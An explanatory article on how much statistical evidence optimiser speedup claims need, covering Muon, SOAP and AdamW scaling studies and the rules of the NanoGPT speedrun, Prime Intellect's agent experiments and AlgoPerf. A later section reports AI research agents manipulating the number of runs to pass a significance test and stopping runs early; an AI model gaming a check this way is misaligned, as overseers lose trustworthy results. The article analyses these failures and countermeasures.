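Suppose a paper claims a speedup of 1.1 for a model trained on 193 billion tokens. That speedup corresponds to a loss gap of 0.189 × (1 − 1.1^(−0.2804)), or 0.0050. With one run of each method, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is −0.0033 to 0.0133, which corresponds to a speedup between 0.94 (6 per cent slower than AdamW) and 1.30 (30 per cent faster). Detecting a true speedup of 1.1 at this training length would take about seven runs of each method, and more if the run-to-run noise is above 0.003.

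Fitting a curve to the baseline averages away little of this noise. The curve for one model size has three constants, and Wen and colleagues usually fitted it to only four data budgets, so it passes close to every AdamW run, even one whose loss was high or low by chance.

Claims of large speedups on short runs are much safer. With 130 million parameters and the smallest data budget, AdamW finished at a loss of 3.529 and Muon at 3.464. If the noise between seeds is 0.003, that gap of 0.065 is about 15 standard errors, which is too large to be explained by luck with the seed.

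A speedup also depends on whether the AdamW run closes the loss gap with more data alone or with a larger model as well. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, the fitted curve implies that closing a gap of 0.01 takes 21 per cent more data if the model stays the same size, but only about 12 per cent more compute if the model and the data grow together. Two papers may therefore report different speedups for the same loss gap.

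Savings in tokens also have to be converted into training time. Wen and colleagues counted tokens, arguing that a good implementation adds less than 10 per cent to the time per step. But an optimiser that needs 1.1 times less data and takes 10 per cent longer per step saves no time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models by measured training time. The reference implementation of Muon's update took up more than half of the training time in those runs. A faster implementation could change that result, and the paper does not cover large distributed training.

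### Why half-finished runs mislead

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. While the rate is high, each step overshoots a little and the weights bounce around, which adds to the loss. This extra loss disappears as the rate falls, so the loss can fall further for an optimiser whose weights were bouncing more.

Suppose that, halfway through training, method A has a loss of 3.20, with 0.10 of it from bouncing, and method B has a loss of 3.17, with 0.03 of it from bouncing. B leads by 0.03. If the learning rate then dropped to zero, A would fall to 3.10 and B to 3.14, putting A ahead by 0.04. Wen and colleagues found that the curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate decays, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

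Finished runs can mislead too if they are short. Semenov and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters using a weight decay of 0.5 rather than the usual 0.1. At 0.5, Lion and a similar method, Signum, beat AdamW at 0.1 for every training length except the longest. AdamW also did better with 0.5 on the shorter runs. A comparison that gave only the new method the higher weight decay could therefore show a win that came from the weight decay and would disappear with longer training.

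Comparing a new method's final loss with the loss partway through an AdamW run can overstate the speedup, because AdamW's learning rate is still fairly high at that point. Suppose the new method finishes at a loss of 3.20 after 10 billion tokens, and a 20-billion-token AdamW run passes 3.20 at 16 billion. The speedup appears to be 1.6. But a separate AdamW run, planned to end at 12 billion tokens with the learning rate fully decayed, might also reach 3.20, and the speedup would then be 1.2. Avoiding this error requires a complete run for every data budget. With budgets of one, two, four and eight times the smallest, each method needs 15 times the compute of its shortest run.

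### Speedups by model size and training length

Wen and colleagues trained models at 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. The influential Chinchilla study found that a ratio of 20 used compute most efficiently, but many current models train on far more. The best speedups over AdamW came from methods that, like Muon, work on whole weight matrices. These speedups were about 1.4 times with 130 million parameters and about 1.3 times with 300 and 520 million. With 1.2 billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter, the speedup was about 1.1 times for Muon and SOAP, and also for NAdamW, which only adds a look-ahead to AdamW's momentum. The lower loss did not improve benchmark results at that size, where AdamW averaged 67.15 per cent and Muon 66.98.

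Seed noise of 0.003 would not easily produce a fall in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1, since the interval for a single pair of runs at 1.1 ends at 1.30. Muon's speedup was also below 1.2 in the shorter runs at 1.2 billion parameters. But these results apply to Muon at the settings chosen for it, which may have suited the larger model less well.

The order of the methods also changed with training length. Muon did best at 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP overtook it at 160 on two of the three smaller models. To check this, Wen and colleagues doubled the training length again on models with 130 and 300 million parameters, and SOAP won on both. They suggest that SOAP's running average of squared gradients, which Muon lacks, becomes more useful in long training.

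The published losses show similar changes for Kron, another method that works on whole matrices, and for MARS, which uses the change in the gradient between steps to reduce gradient noise. The table gives Muon's lead over each, with negative numbers where Muon was behind.

| Parameters | Over Kron, 20 tokens per parameter | Over Kron, 160 | Over MARS, 20 | Over MARS, 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.028 | −0.001 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
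| 300 million | 0.020 | −0.001 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 520 million | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

Wen and colleagues say that Kron overtakes Muon at the longest length, but a lead of 0.001 amounts to a tie. The runs do show that Muon's early lead over Kron disappears at all three sizes.

The loss gap between two optimisers can shrink even when the speedup stays constant, because the loss curve flattens. On the fitted AdamW curve, a constant speedup of 1.3 produces a gap of 0.045 at 2.6 billion tokens but only 0.013 at 193 billion. This may partly explain why Muon's lead over MARS was smaller on the longer runs. But Muon's lead over Kron fell to zero, which a constant speedup can't explain.

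#### The forecast for 7 billion parameters

Wen and colleagues also fitted one curve to Muon's losses and another to AdamW's, each as a function of model size and amount of data. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the published formulas predict that Muon will be slightly worse, with a loss of 2.573 against 2.571 for AdamW. This gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, which is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, the same curves imply a speedup of 1.24, but the measured speedup was 1.1. The curves are too imprecise to determine which optimiser would reach the lower loss at 7 billion parameters.

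Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, examined why such forecasts are fragile. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, in more than 250 runs, and fitted a separate five-constant curve for each optimiser. They then refitted the curves, leaving out one run at a time. One of AdamW's constants had a value of 4,966 and a standard deviation of 4,612 across these refits. Very different sets of constants fitted the observed losses almost equally well, but their predictions can differ outside the range of the data.

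The loss that remains with an infinitely large model and unlimited data should depend mainly on the text, but these separate fits gave 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. The fits by Wen and colleagues reverse the order, with 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. Taken literally, the first pair of fits implies that Muon reaches a lower loss at very large scale, and the second implies that AdamW does.

Volkova and colleagues propose fitting all five constants to AdamW alone, and then describing each other optimiser with two factors:

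$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, and β is now an exponent. A ρ_D of 1.2 means each token has the same effect as 1.2 tokens with AdamW, and ρ_N is the corresponding factor for parameters. Two factors are much easier to estimate than five constants, and Volkova and colleagues report far smaller extrapolation errors. But the formula assumes that both factors are the same at every model size. If Muon's data advantage fades as models grow, a constant ρ_D will hide some of the change.

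### Two benchmarks that rank Muon differently

The benchmark by Semenov and colleagues appeared at about the same time and produced a different ranking. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, performed best, followed by MARS. Muon ranked below both.

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results can't contradict its first place in the other benchmark. Semenov and colleagues tested two versions of Muon. The plain one did badly because it applies no weight decay to the weight matrices, so the fair comparison is with D-Muon, which does. The results for MARS still conflict, because it beat D-Muon in Semenov and colleagues' benchmark but lost to Muon in Wen and colleagues' at all three smaller sizes and all four training lengths.

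Wen and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is batch size. The small models that Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly used about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average noise away, so they should do best with small batches. The second explanation is the learning rate. Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs used larger batches of a million tokens, but with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues had found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million parameters.

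#### Batch size

In the batch-size experiments by Semenov and colleagues, the results for MARS are the reverse of what the explanation predicts. On a model with 124 million parameters, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, where the gradients were noisiest. It improved at 131,000 tokens and was second only to AdEMAMix at 262,000. D-Muon's lead in the shortest small-batch runs also goes against the prediction. AdEMAMix led the longer runs at every batch size tested.

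These small-model batches were all below 400,000 tokens, so the optimisers' order could still change with larger batches. But the 720-million-parameter runs used batches well above that size, and MARS still beat D-Muon. Batch size can explain that result only in combination with the learning rates.

#### Learning rates

The evidence for the learning-rate explanation is better. Semenov and colleagues tried five rates from 0.0001 to 0.002 in long runs of the 124-million-parameter model. SOAP and D-Muon did best at 0.002, the top of the grid, so a higher rate might have improved them further. MARS did almost equally well at every rate, so it had less to gain. A grid that stops too low would then favour MARS, or any other method that is insensitive to the learning rate.

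It doesn't follow that 0.004 to 0.008 would have been right for the larger model. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists the rates that separate searches selected at three model sizes:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.0019 | 0.0192 | 0.0019 |
| 350 million | 0.0011 | 0.0109 | 0.0033 |
| 760 million | 0.0009 | 0.0088 | 0.0020 |

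At 760 million parameters, the rates for AdamW and SOAP are close to the range that Semenov and colleagues used and well below the one recommended by Wen and colleagues. The best rate evidently depends on the rest of the set-up, including the data and batch size. (Muon's rates aren't comparable between papers, because implementations scale its update differently.)

The table also shows why carrying learning rates over from small models is risky. As the models grew, the best rates for AdamW and Muon fell by a factor of about 2.2, while SOAP's barely changed. Under the typical curvature used earlier, loss rises by 0.01 times the square of the learning-rate error, measured in doublings. Keeping the small-model rates would therefore raise the loss by about 0.013 for AdamW and Muon but hardly at all for SOAP, giving SOAP a false lead of about that size.

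Other settings can also reverse a ranking. Semenov and colleagues followed up the original claim for SOAP with a 583-million-parameter model and batches of two million tokens. Compared with the original set-up, they lowered the learning rate further by the end of training, used more weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss. AdamW then beat SOAP. Neither of Wen and colleagues' explanations accounts for the whole disagreement. The most direct test would be to rerun MARS and D-Muon at 720 million parameters with a wider range of learning rates.

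### When the settings change with the model

The speedups may also have fallen because Muon's settings became worse as the models grew. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested this on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same widths and depths that Wen and colleagues used. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model and used fixed rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for the larger models.

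The learning rate is chosen so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. Adam changes every weight by a similar amount, and these changes add up across a layer's inputs, so its learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Muon controls the overall strength of its update matrix, so its learning rate depends only on the ratio of outputs to inputs and stays the same when both double. For all the methods, the weight decay per step should be inversely proportional to width. AdamW's usual formula multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so this reduction happens automatically. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall as width grows, so its weight decay has to be reduced separately.

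With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, an older matrix method on which SOAP builds, kept a speedup of about 1.4 at every size. With the learning rate and weight decay held constant, the speedup disappeared quickly. When Qiu and colleagues changed only Muon's scaling rule, to the one that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell from about 1.4 to below 1.1. To check the rules, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models, and none of these changes improved the loss.

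This is a plausible explanation for the decline that Wen and colleagues measured, but it isn't proof. They adjusted Muon's learning rate for each model size but kept its weight decay coefficient fixed. They fixed a hyperparameter if one value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best result in every setting they tested. By the formula above, a loss difference of 0.0064 at 193 billion tokens is equivalent to about 13 per cent of the data, which is more than the whole speedup of 1.1. Their full search at 1.2 billion parameters covered only AdamW. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* reports separate searches in which Muon's best weight decay fell from 0.056 at 124 million parameters to 0.018 at 760 million, which supports the idea that a fixed value becomes too high as models grow.

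The two studies also differ in training length. Qiu and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter throughout, whereas the figure of 1.1 comes from runs that used 160. Qiu and colleagues also used batches of only about 120,000 tokens, so Muon can clearly beat AdamW without large batches. They expect its advantage to increase with batch size.

### Results with up to 72 billion parameters

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained language models at NVIDIA for the largest published comparison, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. One was an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. The others were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The two largest experiments used a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) trained on 1 trillion.

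Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW. On the 30-billion-parameter model, with batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and had fewer sudden jumps in loss. AdamW got worse with larger batches, while Muon and SOAP still trained well at up to 100 million tokens per batch. These results count against the forecast that Muon's advantage would be gone by 7 billion parameters. They don't show whether Muon's speedup is closer to 1.1 or 1.4, because Khona and colleagues compare losses and benchmark scores but don't report how much AdamW training would be needed to match Muon.

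The benchmark scores are less uniform than the losses. The table gives average scores in per cent. Both methods used the same batch size at 30 billion parameters, but at 72 billion, Muon's batch was twice as large as AdamW's.

| Task | 30 billion, Muon | 30 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.5 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
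| Common sense | 82.4 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 82.7 |

The optimiser that scores higher in mathematics differs between the two models. The scores have no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether this reversal is noise or an effect of the model. In the 72-billion comparison, the Muon run also used larger batches, which grew gradually at the start of training. The comparison therefore shows that the new recipe works, but not how much of the difference came from Muon.

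Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's, then used the same learning rate instead of tuning one for each optimiser. Qiu and colleagues argue that this scaling is the wrong way to adjust Muon for larger models. If they are right, Muon beat AdamW despite a poor setting, which makes its win more convincing. The comparison between Muon and SOAP is much closer. KL-SOAP, an improved version of SOAP, had a slight lead over Muon for most of a run. However, Khona and colleagues did not systematically tune ε, and *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) found that tuning ε was enough to reverse the order of Muon and one version of Shampoo on a 320-million-parameter model.

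Several developers have used Muon at still larger scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, the last of which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Without matching AdamW runs, we cannot measure Muon's speedup on these models.

### What more seeds would have missed

SOAP failed at NVIDIA in a way that repeated runs on a small model could not have revealed. To save time, the standard code updates SOAP's matrices only every few steps, and it leaves out the newest gradient when it does. On a model with 621 million parameters and very large batches, this made the loss oscillate early in training, but the oscillations died down. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same code made training diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the matrices at every step and including the current gradient. More seeds at 621 million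 parameters would have given a more precise estimate of SOAP's final loss at that size, without showing that training would diverge at 8 billion.

Repeating runs reduces uncertainty only for the model, data, batch size and training length used. With a seed noise of 0.003, a hundred runs each of Muon and Kron at 130 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would estimate the average loss gap to within about 0.001. If the true gap is the 0.028 that Wen and colleagues measured, that would be enough to establish Muon's lead in this setting. But the 200 runs would not show whether the lead persists with longer training. A single run of each method at 160 tokens per parameter suggested that it disappears.

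## Rules that decide when a gain counts

Public contest organisers must decide in advance how much evidence a claimed gain needs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people repeat one short training run until they can show that its average loss is low enough. AlgoPerf's organisers repeat the whole tuning procedure on a range of tasks.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In Keller Jordan's speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants race to train a small GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28. The starting version had 124 million parameters. In the main contest, the score is training time, and contestants may change almost anything except the data. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

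The rules in the repository *modded nanogpt*, as they stood in early 2025, require a mean validation loss of at most 3.28 and enough run logs to show this at p < 0.01. The p-value covers only the runs of the final version, not the experiments that came before it. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one, which three students reached after dozens of failed experiments. They added a small learnable gate to the attention layers, which let them train for 30 fewer steps. If somebody tested 40 useless ideas at the 1 per cent level, at least one would pass by luck a third of the time.

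A separate track for optimisers opened in April 2026, and the baselines on *Leaderboard*, its list of results, date from the 26th of that month. The track's model, data and batch size are fixed, so contestants may change only the optimiser and related choices, such as the initial weights, learning rate, schedule and weight decay. The score is the number of steps needed to reach 3.28, with no limit on how long a step takes.

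A new record on this track does not prove that the new method needs fewer steps than the old one. The test compares each configuration with the fixed target of 3.28, not with the previous record. If the old record is 3,000 steps and a new method passes at 2,990, the old method might also have passed at 2,990 if anyone had tested it there.

### Eight runs below 3.27859

The AI company Prime Intellect used the optimiser track to measure how well AI models do research. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 sessions with 18 models. Each session had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, the AI agent had to train its configuration eight times on fixed seeds that it could not change, and the mean loss had to be below

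$$3.28-\frac{0.004}{\sqrt{8}} = 3.27859 .$$

Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0013. The standard error of an eight-run mean is then 0.00046, and the margin of 0.00141 is 3.1 times as large. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a configuration whose true mean is exactly 3.28, and a worse configuration has a smaller chance of passing.

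The margin can also cause a configuration that meets the target to fail. One with a true mean of 3.279 would fail this test 82 per cent of the time. To pass with a probability of 80 per cent, a configuration needs a true mean of about 3.2782, which usually means training for more steps.

The contest accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same method passes Prime Intellect's test only at 3,290. That 40-step gap is two thirds of the lead Claude Opus 4.7 took over the human record in May, when it reached 2,930 steps against 2,990. A difference of a few dozen steps therefore means little unless both configurations passed the same test.

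Prime Intellect scores each model by how much it closed the gap between the baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap. But the human record was submitted under the contest's own rules. If that configuration needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter test, as the baseline did, Fable 5's share would be 87 per cent. The choice of baseline matters much more for small gains. GPT-5.5 finished at 3,234 steps, which is 56 fewer than the baseline under the stricter test but only 16 fewer than the listed baseline of 3,250.

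### Screening on one run, confirming on eight

Checking every idea with eight runs takes too much compute. In an earlier experiment, reported in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 H200-hours for about 10,000 runs. That averages about 1.4 H200-hours per run, or about 11 for eight runs.

The agents screened most ideas on one run. With a seed noise of 0.0013, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.0018, so a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 will look harmful 29 per cent of the time. That falls to 17 per cent with three runs of each version and to 6 per cent with eight.

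In the August experiment, weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after one seed and discarded small gains that did not pass on their own. The stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds, and used eight only when their own noise estimates justified it. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in results to how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Better statistics can't explain all of the difference, because Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation step to scaling bugs in its own code, and running more seeds would have reproduced those bugs.

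Kimi K3 rejected a change to Muon on doubtful evidence. It had found more accurate coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iterations, but a training run with them gave a loss of 3.28895, against 3.28684 with the standard coefficients. If the two runs used different seeds, that gap of 0.0021 is only 1.1 standard errors, and other seeds could easily have reversed the result.

#### Reruns on the same seed

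Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. The agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 sessions, and these sessions cluster near the top of the results. In 42 sessions they also found that the loss changes a little when the same configuration runs again on the same seed, because the GPUs are not fully deterministic. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions.

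This variation is much smaller than the seed noise. Several models therefore compared configurations on one shared seed, hoping to see differences that ordinary single runs would hide. Whether that works depends on how much the true gap between the two configurations changes from seed to seed. Let κ be the standard deviation across reruns on one seed, and ω the standard deviation of the gap across seeds. After r reruns of each configuration on the shared seed, the measured gap has a variance of

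$$\omega^2+\frac{2\kappa^2}{r} .$$

Reruns shrink only the second term. ω may be small enough for the shared seed to help when one hyperparameter changes slightly, but for two different optimisers it may be almost as large as with unrelated seeds, as it was for NorMuon and its schedule-free version. An agent that measures only κ will be far too confident.

#### Going back over old decisions

The stronger agents also retested their earlier decisions. After adding a component, they removed the others one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation had made them useless. Claude Opus 5 set a record by returning to a β₂ setting under a new configuration. A late retest by Fable 5 improved its result by 31 steps.

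Such retests can expose a component that passed by luck. They can also recover a good method that was wrongly rejected. In the first round of the May experiment, the agents tried SOAP and Shampoo but did not always retune the learning rate first, and Prime Intellect doubted that all the rejected methods deserved rejection. In the last round, both agents' best configurations used SOAP on some of the layers.

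#### A noisy ranking of the agents

The eight-run test applies to a configuration, not to the agent that found it. Two sessions of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If session results are normally distributed, this gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48 steps. The best sessions of Fable 5 and Opus 5 were at 3,010 and 3,045 steps after 24 hours, which is closer than two sessions of one model typically are. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger, but Fable 5 had used 8.7 days of agent time and Opus 5 had used 2.9.

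Prime Intellect started at least three sessions for most models and continued the most promising one. This saves compute but also favours lucky sessions. The results separate the strongest models from the weakest, but rankings in the middle of the table, where neighbours differ by 5 or 10 steps, mean very little.

### How a useless change can pass

#### Trying again

If each attempt has a probability p of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

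$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which anybody, including AI agents, can submit as often as they like. On a small language model, they tried the weakest possible check, which compares one new run of the submission with one new run of the current best and accepts any improvement. A submission that only renamed a variable passed 8 out of 20 times. In theory, such a check accepts a useless change half the time.

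The table gives the formula's results for this check and the two speedrun tests. The speedrun results are for a hypothetical configuration whose true mean is exactly 3.28.

| Useless attempts | Eight runs, Prime Intellect | Speedrun rule, p < 0.01 | One run each, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

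A thousand attempts is plausible when two agents can finish 10,000 runs in two weeks. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 1 per cent over that many attempts, the chance on each attempt must be one in 100,000. With a seed noise of 0.0013, this would raise the margin for eight runs only from 0.0014 to 0.0020. The calculation assumes that the noise stays normal far into the tails, which nobody can check with a few dozen runs.

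Fixing the seeds also means that an agent can't wait for luckier losses by resubmitting the same configuration, because it gets almost the same eight losses each time. But a tiny change to the code can still produce new results on the same seeds, so over many submissions the agents may choose settings that happen to suit those eight seeds. Running the final configuration on eight fresh seeds would show whether this had happened.

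*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI research agent for aerospace control problems. The software first measures the seed noise, then quickly tests each configuration on one seed during the search. At the end, it reruns the best few configurations on new seeds and credits an improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and the solution is feasible on every seed.

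Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for each submission. They prove that, with normal noise, any payment rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something for luck, because a useless change can produce any set of scores that a real one can. In their simulation, a test with three runs on each side and a margin of one standard error accepted a useless change 16 per cent of the time. A contributor who submitted 100 copies of the current best earned $6,172 on average, even though fresh runs determined the payments. A fee of $61.78 per submission reduced this profit to about zero, but it also cost honest contributors about 12 per cent of their earnings.

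#### Stopping when the result looks good

In May, a submitter could still choose how many runs to include. The agents' records list a "margin" of 0.00439 for one configuration with 31 runs and 0.00446 for another with eight. These figures make sense if the margin is the mean's distance below the 3.28 target multiplied by √n, where n is the number of runs, and 0.004 is needed to pass. On that reading, the 31-run mean was only 0.0008 below the target, and the eight-run mean was 0.0016 below it.

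This rule has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a false pass for any number of runs fixed in advance. The chance is higher if somebody adds runs one at a time and stops as soon as the margin reaches 0.004. For a configuration with a true mean of exactly 3.28, checking after every run up to the 31st raises the chance of passing to about 1 per cent.

Leaving out bad runs does more damage. Zanolini and Le point out that speedrun contestants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. Under the eight-run margin, a configuration with a true mean loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about 13 per cent of the time if a contestant posted the best eight of 16 runs, and nearly half the time if they posted the best eight of 24.

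In August, Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had manipulated the number of samples to pass the test. Agents also stopped runs too early. In May, Codex sometimes ended a run before its learning rate had come down, when the loss did not reliably predict the final result.

The best configurations in May did something similar by design. Claude's last configuration had a schedule of 3,050 steps but reached the target after about 2,920, with the learning rate still above its planned final value. The rules allow this because only the step at which the loss reaches 3.28 counts. The configuration is good for reaching that loss early but may not be the best for a full 3,050-step run.

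#### Code that changes the noise

Prime Intellect's margin is based on a seed noise of about 0.0013, but a submission that changes the optimiser can also change the noise. If the noise doubled to 0.0026 with no improvement in the mean, the chance of a false pass would rise from 0.1 to 6 per cent. This can happen unintentionally, since a learning rate close to the point of divergence often has this effect.

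On one small model, the training configurations that Zanolini and Le measured had standard deviations from 11 to 112 thousandths of a bit per byte. In their simulation, useless submissions with twice the planned noise made a profit of $10,036 despite the fee. Extra noise also benefits people with a small real improvement. Doubling the noise raised the expected payment by 42 per cent for a true gain of 20 thousandths, which is below the acceptance margin of 31, but lowered it by 9 per cent for a gain of 60.

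A test that estimates the noise from the submitted runs removes most of this advantage. With eight runs, a t-test at the one-in-a-thousand level requires the mean to be 4.8 standard errors below the target instead of 3.1. If the measured noise is 0.0013, the required margin rises from 0.0014 to 0.0022, so honest entrants would need a larger real improvement to pass.

In some contests the submitter can also choose the test data. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to improve a circuit for quantum computers, the test inputs depend on a number in the submission that has no effect on the circuit. For 19 of 400 accepted entries, the submitters had only changed that number until they found better inputs.

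#### A weak baseline

Better hyperparameters cut Muon's entry on the optimiser track from 3,325 steps to 3,250. Anyone who added a useless component to Muon, tuned the combination well and compared it with the older entry could have claimed a gain of 75 steps. A significance test would not have caught the mistake, because the configuration does reach a loss of 3.28 in 3,250 steps.

An open leaderboard offers some protection against weak baselines, since anybody can submit a better-tuned one and take the record back. Finding the cause of a gain is harder. Claude's 2,930-step configuration, reached after thousands of trials, combined several changes to Muon with SOAP on some layers, a new schedule and retuned AdamW settings. Nobody ran a search of that size for plain Muon. The record is valid as a step count, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new update rules and how much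 from the tuning.

Another contest's rules page, *record submissions*, requires an entry to beat the current best loss by at least 0.005 and to provide evidence at p < 0.01. If the contest's noise is like the optimiser track's, 0.005 is nearly four standard deviations of a single run, so a series of tiny lucky gains could not keep lowering the record. A minimum gain also excludes small real improvements, and in the speedrun many such improvements have added up.

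### AlgoPerf: repeating the tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, makes tuning part of what an entrant submits. In its main division, entrants submit the optimiser's code and a single hyperparameter search space for all tasks. The first competition used eight fixed tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of MRI scans. The organisers also tested entries on altered versions of these tasks, so an optimiser tailored to the originals could fail.

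For each task, the organisers ran five separate studies of five tuning trials, with each trial using settings from the entrant's search space. A study's time was the shortest time any of its trials took to reach the target, and the entry's time for the task was the median of the five study times. This amounts to 25 runs per task and 200 for the eight fixed tasks. The original plan of 20 trials per study would have taken 800 runs.

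Picking the best of five trials is reasonable in AlgoPerf, because a user with five trials would do the same. Every entrant gets the same number of trials, and repeating the study five times shows whether a good result depends on a lucky search. Suppose a random setting reaches the target with probability q. A study succeeds if at least one of its five trials does, and the median time exists only if at least three of the five studies succeed. The chance of at least three succeeding is 33 per cent if q is 0.1 and 96 per cent if q is 0.3. An optimiser that is excellent at only one setting in ten will therefore usually do badly in AlgoPerf, though it could hold a speedrun record.

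The final score combines the tasks. Let ρ(r) be the share of tasks on which an entry takes at most r times as long as the fastest entry. The score is the average of this share for r between 1 and 4:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho(r)\,dr .$$

An entry that takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest earns 83 per cent of the credit for that task. The score has no p-value, so a narrow lead may be noise.

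The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won the main division, training about 28 per cent faster than the baseline, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum. AlgoPerf measures time on fixed hardware, so this figure accounts for the extra time that Shampoo's matrix calculations take. A schedule-free version of AdamW won the other division, which allows no tuning by the user. The results date from 2024, before Muon was introduced.

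### What a pass says about larger models

The rules support different claims, partly because different things vary between the runs.

| Rule | What varies | Runs behind a result | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun repository | seed | chosen by the submitter | this configuration averages at most 3.28 on this model |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | seed, from a fixed list | 8 | the same, with no choice of seeds or number of runs |
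| AlgoPerf, main division | seed, settings and task | 200 on the fixed tasks | this method reaches several targets quickly after five tuning trials |

None of these tests includes a large language model. The speedrun's p-value accounts for variation between seeds, but only on one 124-million-parameter model and one dataset, so it would be just as small for a trick that works only in that setup. Some settings in the May records, such as a floor of 0.3825 on the size of updates relative to the weights, look like the result of a long search on a single problem. Prime Intellect says it has no "strong conviction" that methods from this kind of speedrun scale or would be used in real model training.

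Muon is the best evidence that a contest on a small model can find methods that matter at large scale. It helped set the third record in the main speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Muon is one success picked out after the fact from dozens of records, so it is weak evidence of how often the others would carry over.

Finding out takes runs on a larger model. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes about 100 times the compute, or roughly 140 H200-hours per run. One run each of the record configuration and the tuned baseline would take about 280 H200-hours, as much as 25 of the eight-run checks. That is a lot for one comparison, but only 2 per cent of what the two agents used in May.
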